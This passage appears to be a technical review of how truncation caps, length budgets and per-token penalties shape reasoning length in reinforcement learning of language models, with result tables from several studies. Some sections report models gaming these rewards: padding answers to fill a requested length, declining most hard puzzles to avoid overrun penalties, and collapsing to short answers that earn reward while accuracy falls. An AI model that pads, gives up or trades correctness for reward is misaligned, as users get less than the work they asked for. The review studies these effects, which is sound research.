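They attribute the difference to problems that the model always failed or always solved. At the start of training, all 16 attempts scored 0 on nearly half of the problems, mostly because every attempt ran past the cap. Later, all 16 attempts were correct on nearly 40% of the problems, and those answers were much shorter than the answers to problems that the model never solved. In their account, the easy problems came to dominate the batch, and the model overfitted to short answers.

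However, when all 16 answers in a group are correct, each gets an advantage of zero, so the group can't itself train the model to write less. With or without dynamic sampling, the reward signal comes only from problems that the model solves within the cap on some attempts but not others.

The kind of problem that gives mixed results changes during training. Early on, the model reasons correctly on many of these problems but only sometimes finishes in time. Shorter answers therefore earn more reward, and length falls. Once most answers fit, the model increasingly gets mixed results because its reasoning is sometimes wrong, and longer reasoning may then earn more. Dynamic sampling fills all 512 places in the batch with problems that have mixed results. Without it, easy problems that provide no training signal take up nearly 40% of the places and unsolved ones take up some of the rest, so the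 signal for longer reasoning on hard problems is weaker and noisier.

The two curves also average over different problems. Dynamic sampling removes easy problems with short answers from the batch, so the batch average could rise even if the model's answer to each problem stayed the same length. The rise therefore does not show that the model learned to fill the allowance on every task. In the final tests, the model used less than half of the allowance on MATH.

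In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar but milder recovery in response length under a cap of 3,072 tokens. They compared several ways of stopping a model's word choices from becoming too predictable during training. Responses became shorter at first with every method, then slightly longer with the methods that preserved more randomness. All the methods used the same basic training set-up, so continued exploration probably contributed to the recovery.

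### A tighter cap for easier problems

A single cap allows far more tokens than easy problems need, so Liu and colleagues also tried a cap that depends on difficulty. They trained the finished DLER models for another 150 steps, lowering the cap from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 for any problem a model solved in more than half of its attempts.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average length fell from 1,634 to 1,481 tokens on MATH and from 3,230 to 2,878 on AIME-24. Accuracy did not change on MATH. It fell from 55.6% to 53.9% on AIME-24, but AIME-24 has only 30 problems, so the drop could be due to chance.

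The smaller model shows more clearly how shortening spreads from easy problems to hard ones. Its accuracy on AIME-24 stayed at 34.4%, so most problems of that difficulty presumably kept the 4,000-token cap. Yet its AIME-24 answers shrank by 19%, from 3,551 to 2,888 tokens, while its MATH answers shrank by 10%. Some of the drop may come from the extra training alone, but the tighter cap on easy problems probably shortened answers to hard ones as well.

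### Lowering the cap in stages

If truncation taught models to fill their allowance, halving the cap should roughly halve their answers. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, trained three reasoning models under caps of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, using 2,470 past competition problems. They also stated the limit in the prompt during training. In some runs they applied one cap throughout, and in others they lowered it in stages. They tested each model with 32,768 tokens allowed. These are the results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model that Liu and colleagues used:

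| Cap in training | MATH-500 length | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME-24 length | AIME-24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation training | 5,560 | 82.9% | 15,484 | 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 2,709 | 83.8% | 8,301 | 29.0% |
| 2,000 | 2,356 | 82.9% | 7,574 | 27.0% |
| 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 | 1,938 | 83.2% | 5,631 | 27.1% |

Halving the cap from the start shortened one model's answers by 13% on MATH-500 and 9% on AIME-24. For the other two models, the reductions were 15% and 16% on MATH-500 and 13% and 6% on AIME-24. Answer length clearly did not fall in proportion to the cap. However, Hou and colleagues may have narrowed the differences by keeping the version of each model with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on separate competition problems.

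Lowering the cap in stages worked better for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table. A model can learn from a cap only if some of its attempts finish within it. A model that has first adapted to 4,000 tokens will finish more attempts within 3,000 than the original model, so more problems produce a mixture of successes and failures. Staged training also gives the model more practice, which may account for part of the gain.

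With a cap of 2,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the three models' accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower on AIME-24, but no more than 1 point lower on MATH-500. The larger cap helped more on the harder AIME-24 problems, so the additional length there was at least partly productive.

Truncation also did well against a reward that explicitly favoured shorter answers. Hou and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same data with a length penalty taken from Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. Both methods reached 27.1% on AIME-24, but the penalised model used 6,617 tokens on average, compared with 5,631 for the model trained with staged caps. The staged caps also gave shorter answers and slightly higher accuracy on the other three test sets. This shows that a model can learn to use fairly few tokens without any penalty on tokens below the cap, but they tested only one penalty design, so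 the result doesn't show that caps beat penalties in general.

The shortening carried over to subjects outside the training data. After staged training on mathematics alone, average length on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 2,816 to 1,243 tokens, even though the cap had never applied to those questions. Accuracy slipped from 49.1% to 48.3%. This supports the idea that truncation weakens the model's general habits rather than teaching it a separate length for each kind of task.

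On AIME-24, even the model trained in stages gave answers that averaged almost three times its final cap. Hou and colleagues take such overruns as a sign that the model can still reason at length when a problem needs it. Another possible explanation is that when every attempt at a problem runs past the cap, they all earn 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem about when to stop.

### When tasks of unequal difficulty share one limit

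A single cap can cut off far more answers on hard tasks than on easy ones. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Before training, 90% of its answers to hard puzzles reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 25% for easy puzzles. If every hard puzzle had the same 90% rate, all eight attempts would run out of tokens in about 43% of the groups of eight attempts, and the cap would not favor any attempt over another. This would almost never happen on easy puzzles.

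Reinforced Hesitation trains a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative reward for a wrong answer. The penalty for exceeding the token limit is one and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer in the right format. During training, responses became shorter, and formatting errors, which included overruns, fell almost to zero. But at most penalty levels, the trained models declined to answer between 60% and 95% of the hard puzzles. Declining is one way to stay within the limit, so the drop in overruns doesn't show that the models learned to solve hard puzzles in fewer tokens.

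*The Halt Vector* measures the mismatch between one limit and many tasks more directly. It scores eight saved attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems under different rules, without training a model. Correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. With one token limit for every problem, all eight attempts received the same score on about 52% of the problems, so training on those problems would teach a model nothing. When each problem had its own limit, short enough that only about 30% of its correct answers would fit, that share fell to about 1%.

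A better signal in the scoring exercise did not lead to better training. In training runs, the best method with a separate budget for each problem cut average thinking on the AMC test from 6,280 to 5,996 tokens. A simple penalty applied equally to every problem cut it slightly more, to 5,911. The budgets differed from the limits in the scoring exercise, but the result suggests that a model may not learn everything a reward could in principle teach.

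*Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* studies budget forcing, which means stopping a model's reasoning at a set length or adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. The researchers first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens, then trained it by reinforcement learning on grade-school problems with a limit of only 512 tokens. The model, which had just learned to write far more than the limit allowed, hit the limit for 2,000 steps before settling at around 350 tokens. The slow start may also reflect a lack of signal, since rewards don't differ within a group when every answer is unfinished.

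The cap alone might not have produced the later drop in length, because the reward also favoured correct answers that were shorter than the group's average and subtracted 1 for unfinished answers. Shortening a correct answer could therefore still raise its reward after it fit within the cap. When the researchers later allowed 32,000 tokens, the model used 669 on average, down from 5,158 before reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was 65%, down from 67%.

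In both studies where many answers visibly clustered at the length cap, the clustering was present at the start of training. The models already tended to write long answers, and training under a limit reduced that tendency.

### Do lengths cluster near the cap?

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, stripped truncation down further. Their model generates answers, a filter keeps only the correct ones of at most 3,500 tokens, and the model then trains to imitate those. Their results and those of the two other truncation studies can be set side by side, because all three used the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and tested it with far more tokens than the training cap allowed:

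| Study | Cap | Average on MATH | Share of cap | Average on AIME-24 | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4,000 | 1,652 | 41% | 3,551 | 89% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3,500 | 1,354 | 39% | 3,808 | 109% |
| Hou and colleagues, single cap | 4,000 | 2,709 | 68% | 8,301 | 208% |

On the easier problems, none of the averages is close to the cap. Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model is an even clearer example. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, training cut its average length from 1,701 tokens, about half of the 3,500-token cap, to 498 with no loss of accuracy. If the model had learned to use up its allowance, its average would have risen.

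On AIME-24, two of the three averages are within about 10% of the cap. The third is more than twice as high, although Liu and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both used a 4,000-token cap. Those two studies differed in training method, problem set and the choice of which version to keep, and together these differences mattered more than the cap.

An average length, whether near the cap or far above it, doesn't show whether individual answers cluster near the cap. For example, an average of 8,301 tokens could come from a model that usually stops at about 4,000 but runs on to the 32,768-token test limit in 15% of its attempts. It could also come from lengths spread evenly over a wide range. A histogram for each level of difficulty would distinguish the two, but these studies mostly report averages. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the length of repeated answers to the same AIME-24 problem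 varied, relative to the average length, and found less variation in their model than in one trained with ThinkPrune. Steadier lengths would let a model work closer to a cap without exceeding it, but a measure of spread doesn't show where the answers cluster.

Liu and colleagues' data allow a rough split of one of the averages into correct and incorrect answers. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers on AIME-24 averaged 108 steps of about 29 tokens each, and its incorrect answers averaged 131 steps of about 30. Multiplying these gives about 3,100 tokens for a correct answer and 3,900 for an incorrect one. These estimates are probably a little high, since the same calculation for all answers together overshoots the reported average by 6%. If lengths cluster near the cap anywhere, they probably do so among failed attempts at hard problems. Truncation is unlikely to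 have caused the difference between correct and incorrect answers, because the original model's incorrect answers were about three times as long as its correct ones. Training reduced that ratio to about 1.25, even though a wrong answer earns no reward at any length.

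## Budgets on average length and budgets stated in the prompt

A developer can also set a budget without removing all reward from every answer that exceeds it. One method limits the average length of the model's answers during training and adjusts a penalty until the average fits. Another states a budget in each prompt and bases part of the reward on how the answer's length compares with it. Such rewards can vary with length below the budget as well as above it, and that variation largely determines whether a model learns to use its full allowance.

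### A penalty that adjusts itself

*LACONIC* maximises the task reward while keeping the average length of all answers within a budget $B$. Hard problems can use more than $B$ as long as easy ones use less. After each batch, the method compares the batch's average length $\bar{L}$ with the budget and updates the penalty multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \min\Big(\Lambda,\; \max\big(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\tfrac{\bar{L} - B}{B}\big)\Big)$$

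The minimum and maximum keep the multiplier between 0 and a ceiling $\Lambda$. Otherwise this is the usual update for a constrained problem, with length measured as a fraction of the budget. The cost of a single answer of length $L$ takes a different form:

$$c = \max\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\; 0\right)$$

The model's reward is the task reward minus $\lambda c$, where the cost $c$ is zero up to the budget and grows with each token beyond it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 900 tokens therefore earns the same as one of 2,000. A version that penalized tokens from the first one on made answers shrink to almost nothing early in training. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, its maximum in several of the runs, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.85 and a wrong one earns −0.15. Unlike plain truncation, this penalty directly discourages long attempts that fail.

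The ceiling on the multiplier stops the penalty from outweighing correctness. A wrong answer within the budget earns 0, and a very high multiplier would push a long correct answer below 0. A ceiling of $B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer the training allows, prevents this. For a budget of 1,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is one third.

The average should settle at the budget because of a feedback loop:

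1. While the average is above the budget, the multiplier rises, and the model learns to shorten the answers that exceed it.
2. Once the average falls below the budget, the multiplier falls towards zero.
3. As the penalty fades, the task reward dominates again. If longer working solves more problems, answers grow.
4. Between zero and the ceiling, the multiplier stops moving only when the average length equals the budget.

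The last step is an instance of complementary slackness. If the model's answers are short to begin with, the multiplier stays at zero and nothing pulls the average up to the budget.

The convergence proof in *LACONIC* assumes that average length falls smoothly as the multiplier rises. The earlier example with only short and long attempts breaks this assumption, because a tiny change in the multiplier switches the best policy between short attempts and long ones. The paper also proves that clipping the cost loses at most $B/L_{\max}$ of the reward. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, this bound allows a loss of half the largest possible reward, so the experiments are more informative than the bound.

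In the main experiments, DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained for 300 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with budgets of 2,000, 1,750, 1,500 and 1,000 tokens. In every run, the average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it. Changing the step size $\eta$ tenfold made little difference to the final test lengths.

Keeping the multiplier fixed gave much less control over length. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, average test length ranged from 3,396 at a multiplier of 0.001 to 1,528 at 0.05. At 0.05, the model's average accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 47.1% for the self-adjusting version, which used slightly more tokens.

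### How easy and hard problems share an average budget

The training runs also cut answers off at 4,000 tokens, so they combined an average budget with truncation. A run with truncation alone helps to separate the two. All the tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens:

| Training | AIME-24 length | Olympiad length | Minerva length | MATH length | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8,140 | 5,410 | 4,134 | 3,019 | 51.1% |
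| Truncation at 4,000 only | 6,122 | 3,418 | 2,630 | 1,767 | 48.4% |
| With average budget of 2,000 | 3,976 | 2,448 | 1,869 | 1,556 | 50.3% |
| With average budget of 1,500 | 3,458 | 2,084 | 1,582 | 1,353 | 48.3% |
| With average budget of 1,000 | 2,665 | 1,669 | 1,189 | 1,049 | 47.1% |

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model used 22% less than the budget on MATH, the easiest test, and almost twice the budget on AIME-24, the hardest. It did not have to pad easy answers or squeeze every hard one into 2,000 tokens to fit an average budget. But the starting model already wrote 2.7 times as much on AIME-24 as on MATH, and the models trained with an average budget wrote roughly 2.5 times as much. So the way the model divides tokens between easy and hard problems mostly reflects what it did before training.

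Truncation alone had already brought MATH answers under 2,000 tokens. Adding the budget shortened them by another 12% and shortened AIME-24 answers by 35%. The clipped penalty should shorten AIME-24 answers more, because it applies only to answers that exceed the budget, and most of those are attempts at hard problems.

Halving the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 shortened answers by a third on both tests. When Hou and colleagues halved a hard cap, a closely related model's answers became only about a tenth shorter. The two studies differ in other ways, but a penalty that keeps rising until the average length meets the budget should control length more tightly than a cap, which has less effect once most answers finish within it.

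Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens also improved accuracy, by 1.9 percentage points on MATH and 6.7 on AIME-24. The AIME-24 figure is uncertain because the test is small, but the gains suggest that at least some of the extra tokens the model used were helpful.

### A length requested in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained the same DeepScaleR model to follow a length instruction. They added a sentence such as "Think for 2,048 tokens" to each problem, with the number chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. They wrote two reward rules, in which $B$ is the number in the prompt, $L$ is the length of the answer, and the first factor or term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

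L1-Exact subtracts a penalty for any difference from the requested length:

$$R_{\text{exact}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|B - L|$$

L1-Max treats the number as a maximum and multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that is larger when the answer is shorter:

$$R_{\text{max}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(B - L) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Aggarwal and Welleck set $\alpha$ to 0.0003 for L1-Exact. Using the same value for L1-Max, these are the rewards for correct answers when the limit or requested length is 4,000 tokens:

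| Answer length (tokens) | Hard cap | Clipped cost, multiplier 0.3 | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3,900 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 4,500 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Below 4,000 tokens, only the two L1 rules distinguish between correct answers. Under L1-Max, the reward falls as the answer approaches the limit, so finishing early pays. (It pays only up to a point: once an answer is about 1,670 tokens under the limit, shortening it further gains nothing.)

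L1-Exact trains a model to use its full allowance. If the prompt requests 4,000 tokens and the model can solve the problem in 900, adding 3,000 tokens of padding raises its reward from 0.07 to 0.97. The length penalty can outweigh correctness, since a correct answer of 600 tokens receives −0.02, less than a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck point out that this reward pushes the model to match the requested length even when fewer tokens would do. The number in the prompt is a target because they wanted users to be able to choose how much a model thinks.

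The two models behaved as their rewards would suggest. In *LACONIC*'s comparison, L1-Exact averaged 3,734 tokens on MATH and L1-Max averaged 1,912. L1-Exact was slightly less accurate, at 82.6% against 83.5%, so its extra 1,800 tokens look like wasteful saturation. The starting model had used only 3,019 tokens on MATH, so answers to easy problems were longer after L1-Exact training. L1-Exact averaged between 3,734 and 4,138 tokens on all four tests, although the starting model had used 8,140 on the hardest.

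In the same comparison with a larger model of 8 billion parameters, L1-Exact and L1-Max wrote almost the same amount, averaging 1,170 and 1,192 tokens across the tests. This is consistent with the earlier result because L1-Exact is meant to write as much as the prompt requests, so with a small enough request it will be as brief as L1-Max.

L1-Exact's average answer length on mathematics tests was within about 3% of the requested length. Answers that were too long and too short cancel out in that average, and the typical error for a single answer was about 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced the typical error to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy when the requested length was large. Aggarwal and Welleck suspect that stricter adherence left the model less free to write long answers to the hardest problems.

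The length control carried over only partly to other subjects. On general-knowledge questions, the average length missed the requested length by 41%, mostly when the prompt asked for long answers to questions that gained little from long reasoning. After the extra 500 training steps, the error fell to 24%. If most of those misses were answers that stopped early, more training on mathematics made the model pad its answers to unrelated questions.

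Not all of the added text was padding. Words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512, and accuracy on the mathematics tests rose steadily with the logarithm of length. L1-Exact rewards filling the allowance equally on hard problems, where it can be productive, and on easy ones, where it can be wasteful.

The habit of using the full allowance also seems easy to change. Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1-Exact for 700 steps, then trained it for another 120 to make L1-Max. During those 120 steps, they kept the L1-Exact reward for prompts that asked for an exact length and used the L1-Max reward for the rest. The model could therefore learn to fill the allowance or finish early depending on the prompt's wording, which is closer to following an instruction than to a general tendency to use everything available.

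*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used the L1-Exact rule on a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters. The company Prime Intellect trained the model on mathematics and coding problems, using contributors' computers around the world. The researchers said the rule was meant to let users set a thinking budget. To make the rule easier to learn, they chose requested lengths from a short list, which in the main run was 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens.

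They also set $\alpha$ to 0.0003, which is a heavy penalty at these lengths. With a requested length of 10,000 tokens, a correct answer of 6,000 earns −0.2, while a wrong answer of exactly 10,000 earns 0. Even so, the model was slow to learn the requested lengths, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that the runs were too short to teach it to keep precisely to a budget. Its success at solving problems did rise markedly. Even when the reward favours filling an allowance, a model may need a lot of training before it does so.

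### Answers that stay well below the budget

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *PIXELTHINK*, found the opposite of saturation in a model that picks out objects in images from a description, such as a phrase about one person in a crowd. The model writes a short piece of reasoning and then marks the object's position, which a second model turns into an exact outline.

The budget depends on difficulty, which a larger model scores in advance. Easy examples get 96 tokens. Hard examples get at least 256, plus up to 25 more if the model is uncertain of its own words. Examples of medium difficulty, which make up more than half of the training set, have no budget. The program multiplies the reward by

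$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.002\,(L - B) & \text{if } L > B \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This has the same flat shape below the budget as the clipped cost in *LACONIC*. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own versions of the two L1 rewards. Those versions used one fixed length for every example and did not state it in the prompt. The table gives average reasoning lengths in tokens on the test images, and an accuracy score for how well the outlines overlapped with the correct ones:

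| Training | Budget or target | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length reward | none | 85 | 91 | 95 | 58.2 |
| L1-Exact | 64 | 68 | 66 | 61 | 39.6 |
| L1-Max | 128 | 60 | 61 | 63 | 58.2 |
| Penalty above the budget only | 96 easy, 256 or more hard | 45 | 47 | 52 | 60.2 |

The model penalized only for exceeding its budget used less than half of that budget on easy examples and about a fifth on hard ones. Its outlines were slightly more accurate than those of the model without a length reward. L1-Exact stayed close to its target of 64 tokens at every level of difficulty, and its accuracy dropped sharply. L1-Max used about half of its 128 tokens.

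Even without a length reward, the model averaged 85 tokens on easy examples and 95 on hard ones, already below the budgets of 96 and 256. The reward didn't favour longer reasoning for its own sake, and longer reasoning didn't improve the outlines. In the *LACONIC* experiments, by contrast, the starting model averaged more than 5,000 tokens across the tests, far above any of the budgets, and training shortened its answers until the average fitted. Larger budgets brought higher accuracy in those experiments, which helps to explain why the average then stayed near the budget instead of falling much further. Neither reward changes with length below the limit, so the different outcomes probably come from the tasks, since the budgets were binding for mathematics but not for images.

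A flat reward explains why the image model didn't fill its budget, but not why its reasoning became half as long. Wang and colleagues suggest that the soft penalty encourages caution and that the reward implicitly penalises reasoning that doesn't improve accuracy, but their formula contains no such penalty below the budget. The pressure more likely came from easy examples on which the reasoning happened to exceed 96 tokens. Under GRPO, which they used, even a small deduction can matter when the attempts in a group are otherwise equally good. Shorter reasoning on easy examples could then have spread to the others, because the model uses the same prompt and network for every example. Wang and colleagues give this shared setup as a reason why lengths converged across difficulty levels.

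Another of their experiments fits this explanation: average length fell from 47 to 25 tokens when they lowered the easy budget from 96 to 64. But a further experiment shows that the reward controlled length only loosely. When they raised the maximum extra allowance for uncertainty on hard examples from 25 to 35 tokens, average length rose from 47 to 71. Adding at most 10 tokens to a budget that the model's typical answer never came near should have had almost no effect. Much of the difference may be variation between training runs, as one would expect when many different lengths earn the same reward.

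### Clusters in deployed models

Companies usually keep secret the rewards they use to train commercial models, so outsiders often see only the lengths of the resulting outputs. In *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering* (2026), vguptaa45, a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reported that GPT-5.5's responses used exactly 516 reasoning tokens disproportionately often, with further spikes around 1,034 and 1,552.

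The spikes are 518 tokens apart, and a model that had learned to fill a series of budgets would probably be less exact. Even L1-Exact, which was trained specifically to hit a requested length, typically missed by 18%. The spacing could also come from software that handles reasoning in fixed blocks, from a limit applied while the model is running, or from the way the system counts tokens. Nobody can identify the cause from the counts alone, but someone with access to the system could change the suspected limit and see whether the spikes move. They could also check whether the spikes were already present in the model's outputs during training.

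## Charging for every token

A penalty on every token encourages shorter answers even when a model is below its limit or has no limit. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per token, using another 100 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than $100\lambda$. Truncation and the clipped penalty in *LACONIC* don't discourage extra tokens in an answer that stays within the limit.

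### How to set the charge

The simplest price takes the same amount off for each token on every problem. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, instead compare each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem. Their reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,\Big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{L - \bar{L}}{s}\Big)\Big)$$

$L$ is the answer's length, and $\bar{L}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the average length. The coefficient $\alpha$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the charge. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90, one a standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95. A wrong answer earns 0 at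 any length.

This relative penalty is smaller per token on hard problems, where lengths vary more. If correct answers to an easy problem have a standard deviation of 300 tokens, adding 100 tokens to an answer of average length lowers its reward by about 0.017. If the standard deviation is 3,000, the reward falls by about 0.0017. But the penalty per token also grows as a model learns to give shorter answers. If a model halves the length of all its answers to a problem, the average and the standard deviation halve too, so every reward stays the same but the penalty per token doubles, whereas a fixed penalty per token would not change.

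The penalty for using resources can also depend on the budget. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent whose correct answers earn extra reward in proportion to the share of the budget left unused. Each tool call removes a tenth of that extra reward when the budget is 10 calls, and a fortieth when it is 40. A larger budget therefore reduces the penalty per call but doesn't eliminate it. A correct attempt also earns extra reward for using less of the budget than the agent's other correct attempts. The method multiplies both rewards by the share of attempts that were correct, so the agent has less incentive to save on hard questions. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, the incentive is one eighth of what it would be if all were correct.

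### Easy answers shrink more than hard ones

Arora and Zanette trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 mathematics problems. Training took only 100 steps, with eight attempts at each problem and up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. After training, one version of the 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, with similar accuracy. It used 30% fewer on MATH, where accuracy fell by 1%, and 16% fewer on AIME-24, where accuracy rose slightly.

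Answers on MATH and AIME-24 became shorter even with $\alpha = 0$, which removes the length penalty, so some of that shortening would have happened anyway. Arora and Zanette suspect this was because the models had never been through reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy. The $\alpha = 0$ run is therefore a better baseline than the original model. Compared with that run, the model trained with $\alpha = 0.2$ used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME-24. A larger reduction on GSM8K is desirable because answers to easier problems have more unnecessary tokens to cut.

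Raising the coefficient reduced both token use and accuracy. On the training problems, higher coefficients cut token use by up to half while keeping accuracy at its starting level, and lower ones cut it less but improved accuracy. On AIME-24, $\alpha = 0.2$ reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's average from about 14,000 tokens to about 9,000 and lowered its accuracy by 2%. Accuracy fell most at $\alpha = 0.4$. Answers in that run shortened quickly, probably too quickly for the model to adapt, according to Arora and Zanette.

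They also prove that the best policy under the charge is still 100% accurate, but the proof assumes a model that can learn a correct response to every problem and give it every time. A real model has to choose between a long attempt and a shorter, less reliable one. With $\alpha = 0.2$, any correct answer earns a reward between 0.8 and 1. If a long attempt succeeds 60% of the time, a quick answer can therefore earn more on average once it succeeds more than 48% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.4$, that threshold may be as low as 36%. So a charge on correct answers can still reward a model for giving up some accuracy, though $\alpha$ limits how much.

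### A bonus for finishing under a target

When Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried the relative charge in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, accuracy fell early in training while total reward rose, because the model had learned to earn reward with very short answers. The effect was strongest on simple questions, which is consistent with the charge getting steeper as answers get shorter.

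Their own method, LASER, gives correct answers a bonus for finishing within a target length. In a typical setting, the target is 4,096 tokens and the hard cap is 16,384. A correct answer earns 1.5 if it meets the target and 1 if it doesn't, while a wrong answer earns −0.5. A long correct answer still earns far more than a wrong one, whereas it would count as a failure if responses were cut off at the target. But because LASER doesn't penalize each token, a correct answer of 900 tokens earns the same as one of 4,000, and the model has no more reason to stop early than it would under a cap.

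A variant called LASER-D restores some of that pressure by adjusting the target. It sorts problems into easy, medium and hard according to how many attempts succeed, and gives each group its own target. Every 20 steps or so, it resets the targets by estimating how many complete, correct answers would fit within different lengths. If answers to easy problems get shorter, a lower target will cover the same share of them, so the target can fall too. Another variant, LASER-DE, also encourages longer exploration after wrong answers. With these variants, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME-24 rose by 6.1 percentage points while it used 63% fewer tokens.

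Plain truncation did much worse in the same study:

| Cap in training | MATH-500 length | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME-24 length | AIME-24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5,042 | 83.9% | 15,956 | 28.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,795 | 81.8% | 4,465 | 24.8% |
| 4,096 | 1,054 | 77.7% | 2,481 | 19.2% |

Halving the cap shortened answers by 41% on MATH-500 and 44% on AIME-24, far more than the 13% and 9% that Hou and colleagues saw with the same starting model. Average answer lengths were still well below their caps.

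DLER, by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, used the same starting model and a similar cap but reported about 34% accuracy on AIME-24 instead of 19%. The gap supports their view that the training method caused the lower accuracy, rather than the cap. It also means that differences of a few points between reward designs from different papers are weak evidence about the rewards themselves.

### Collapse to very short answers

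The early version of *LACONIC* that made answers shrink to almost nothing used a linear length penalty. It subtracted $\lambda(L - B)/B$ from every answer's reward, right or wrong, where $L$ is the answer's length and $B$ is the average budget. Whenever $\lambda$ was above zero, this penalty favored shorter answers at every length.

Problems that a model always fails probably cause much of the trouble. If all four answers in the first worked example were wrong, the same penalty per token would give them rewards from −0.09 for the shortest to −0.39 for the longest. GRPO would then give them the same advantages as when all four were correct, so the model would learn to give shorter wrong answers. As its answers get shorter, it fails on more problems, and more groups train it to shorten them further.

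*LACONIC* lowers its multiplier $\lambda$ once the average length is within the budget, but this doesn't weaken the push toward shorter answers in groups where the answers are all correct or all equally wrong. GRPO's scaling cancels $\lambda$ in those groups, so the push stays at full strength until $\lambda$ reaches exactly zero.

Arora and Zanette found the same cancellation with correct answers. If all the answers to a problem are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, the best one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{3}$ for any $\alpha$. When they divided by the standard deviation, length dropped quickly and accuracy dropped sharply. They left the division out of their main experiments.

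A linear penalty doesn't always cause collapse. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that one improved both accuracy and efficiency in a 7-billion-parameter model making yes-or-no judgments about stories. The penalty rose from 0 to 0.5 as an answer approached the maximum length. A guess is right about half the time, and reasoning that uses a fifth of the maximum length incurs a penalty of 0.1, so it increases the expected reward if it raises accuracy above 60%. The researchers expected the penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

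### Giving up on hard tasks

A price that suits easy tasks can sharply reduce success on hard ones. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, at a price of 0.00005 per token, the best policy uses 5,690 tokens on a hard task and succeeds 85% of the time. Raising the price to 0.0002 reduces this to about 1,530 tokens and a 40% success rate. On an easy task, the same increase lowers success only from 98.5% to 94%. At 0.0005, the best policy doesn't attempt hard tasks at all, because the price of even the first token exceeds the expected reward it adds, but it still solves 85% of the easy ones.

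If tokens really cost as much as the penalty implies, the developer should want the model to skip hard tasks. But developers often choose the penalty to get a convenient average length, and then it has no particular connection to the value of a solved problem.

 

*StartLux-Decision* penalizes reasoning beyond a soft token budget. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model and a budget of 2,048 tokens, the effect varied within a single set of questions. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions where the model had used fewer than 512 tokens before this training, and fell by 5.9 points where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095. A tighter budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy on the paired test questions to about 53%, compared with 61.7% without a penalty.

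### When a cheap wrong answer beats an expensive right one

A length penalty on every answer can make a correct answer earn less than a shorter wrong one. This happens when the difference in their lengths, multiplied by the penalty per token, is more than 1. At 0.0001 per token, the difference must be more than 10,000 tokens, which is realistic for a model that averages 14,000 on AIME-24.

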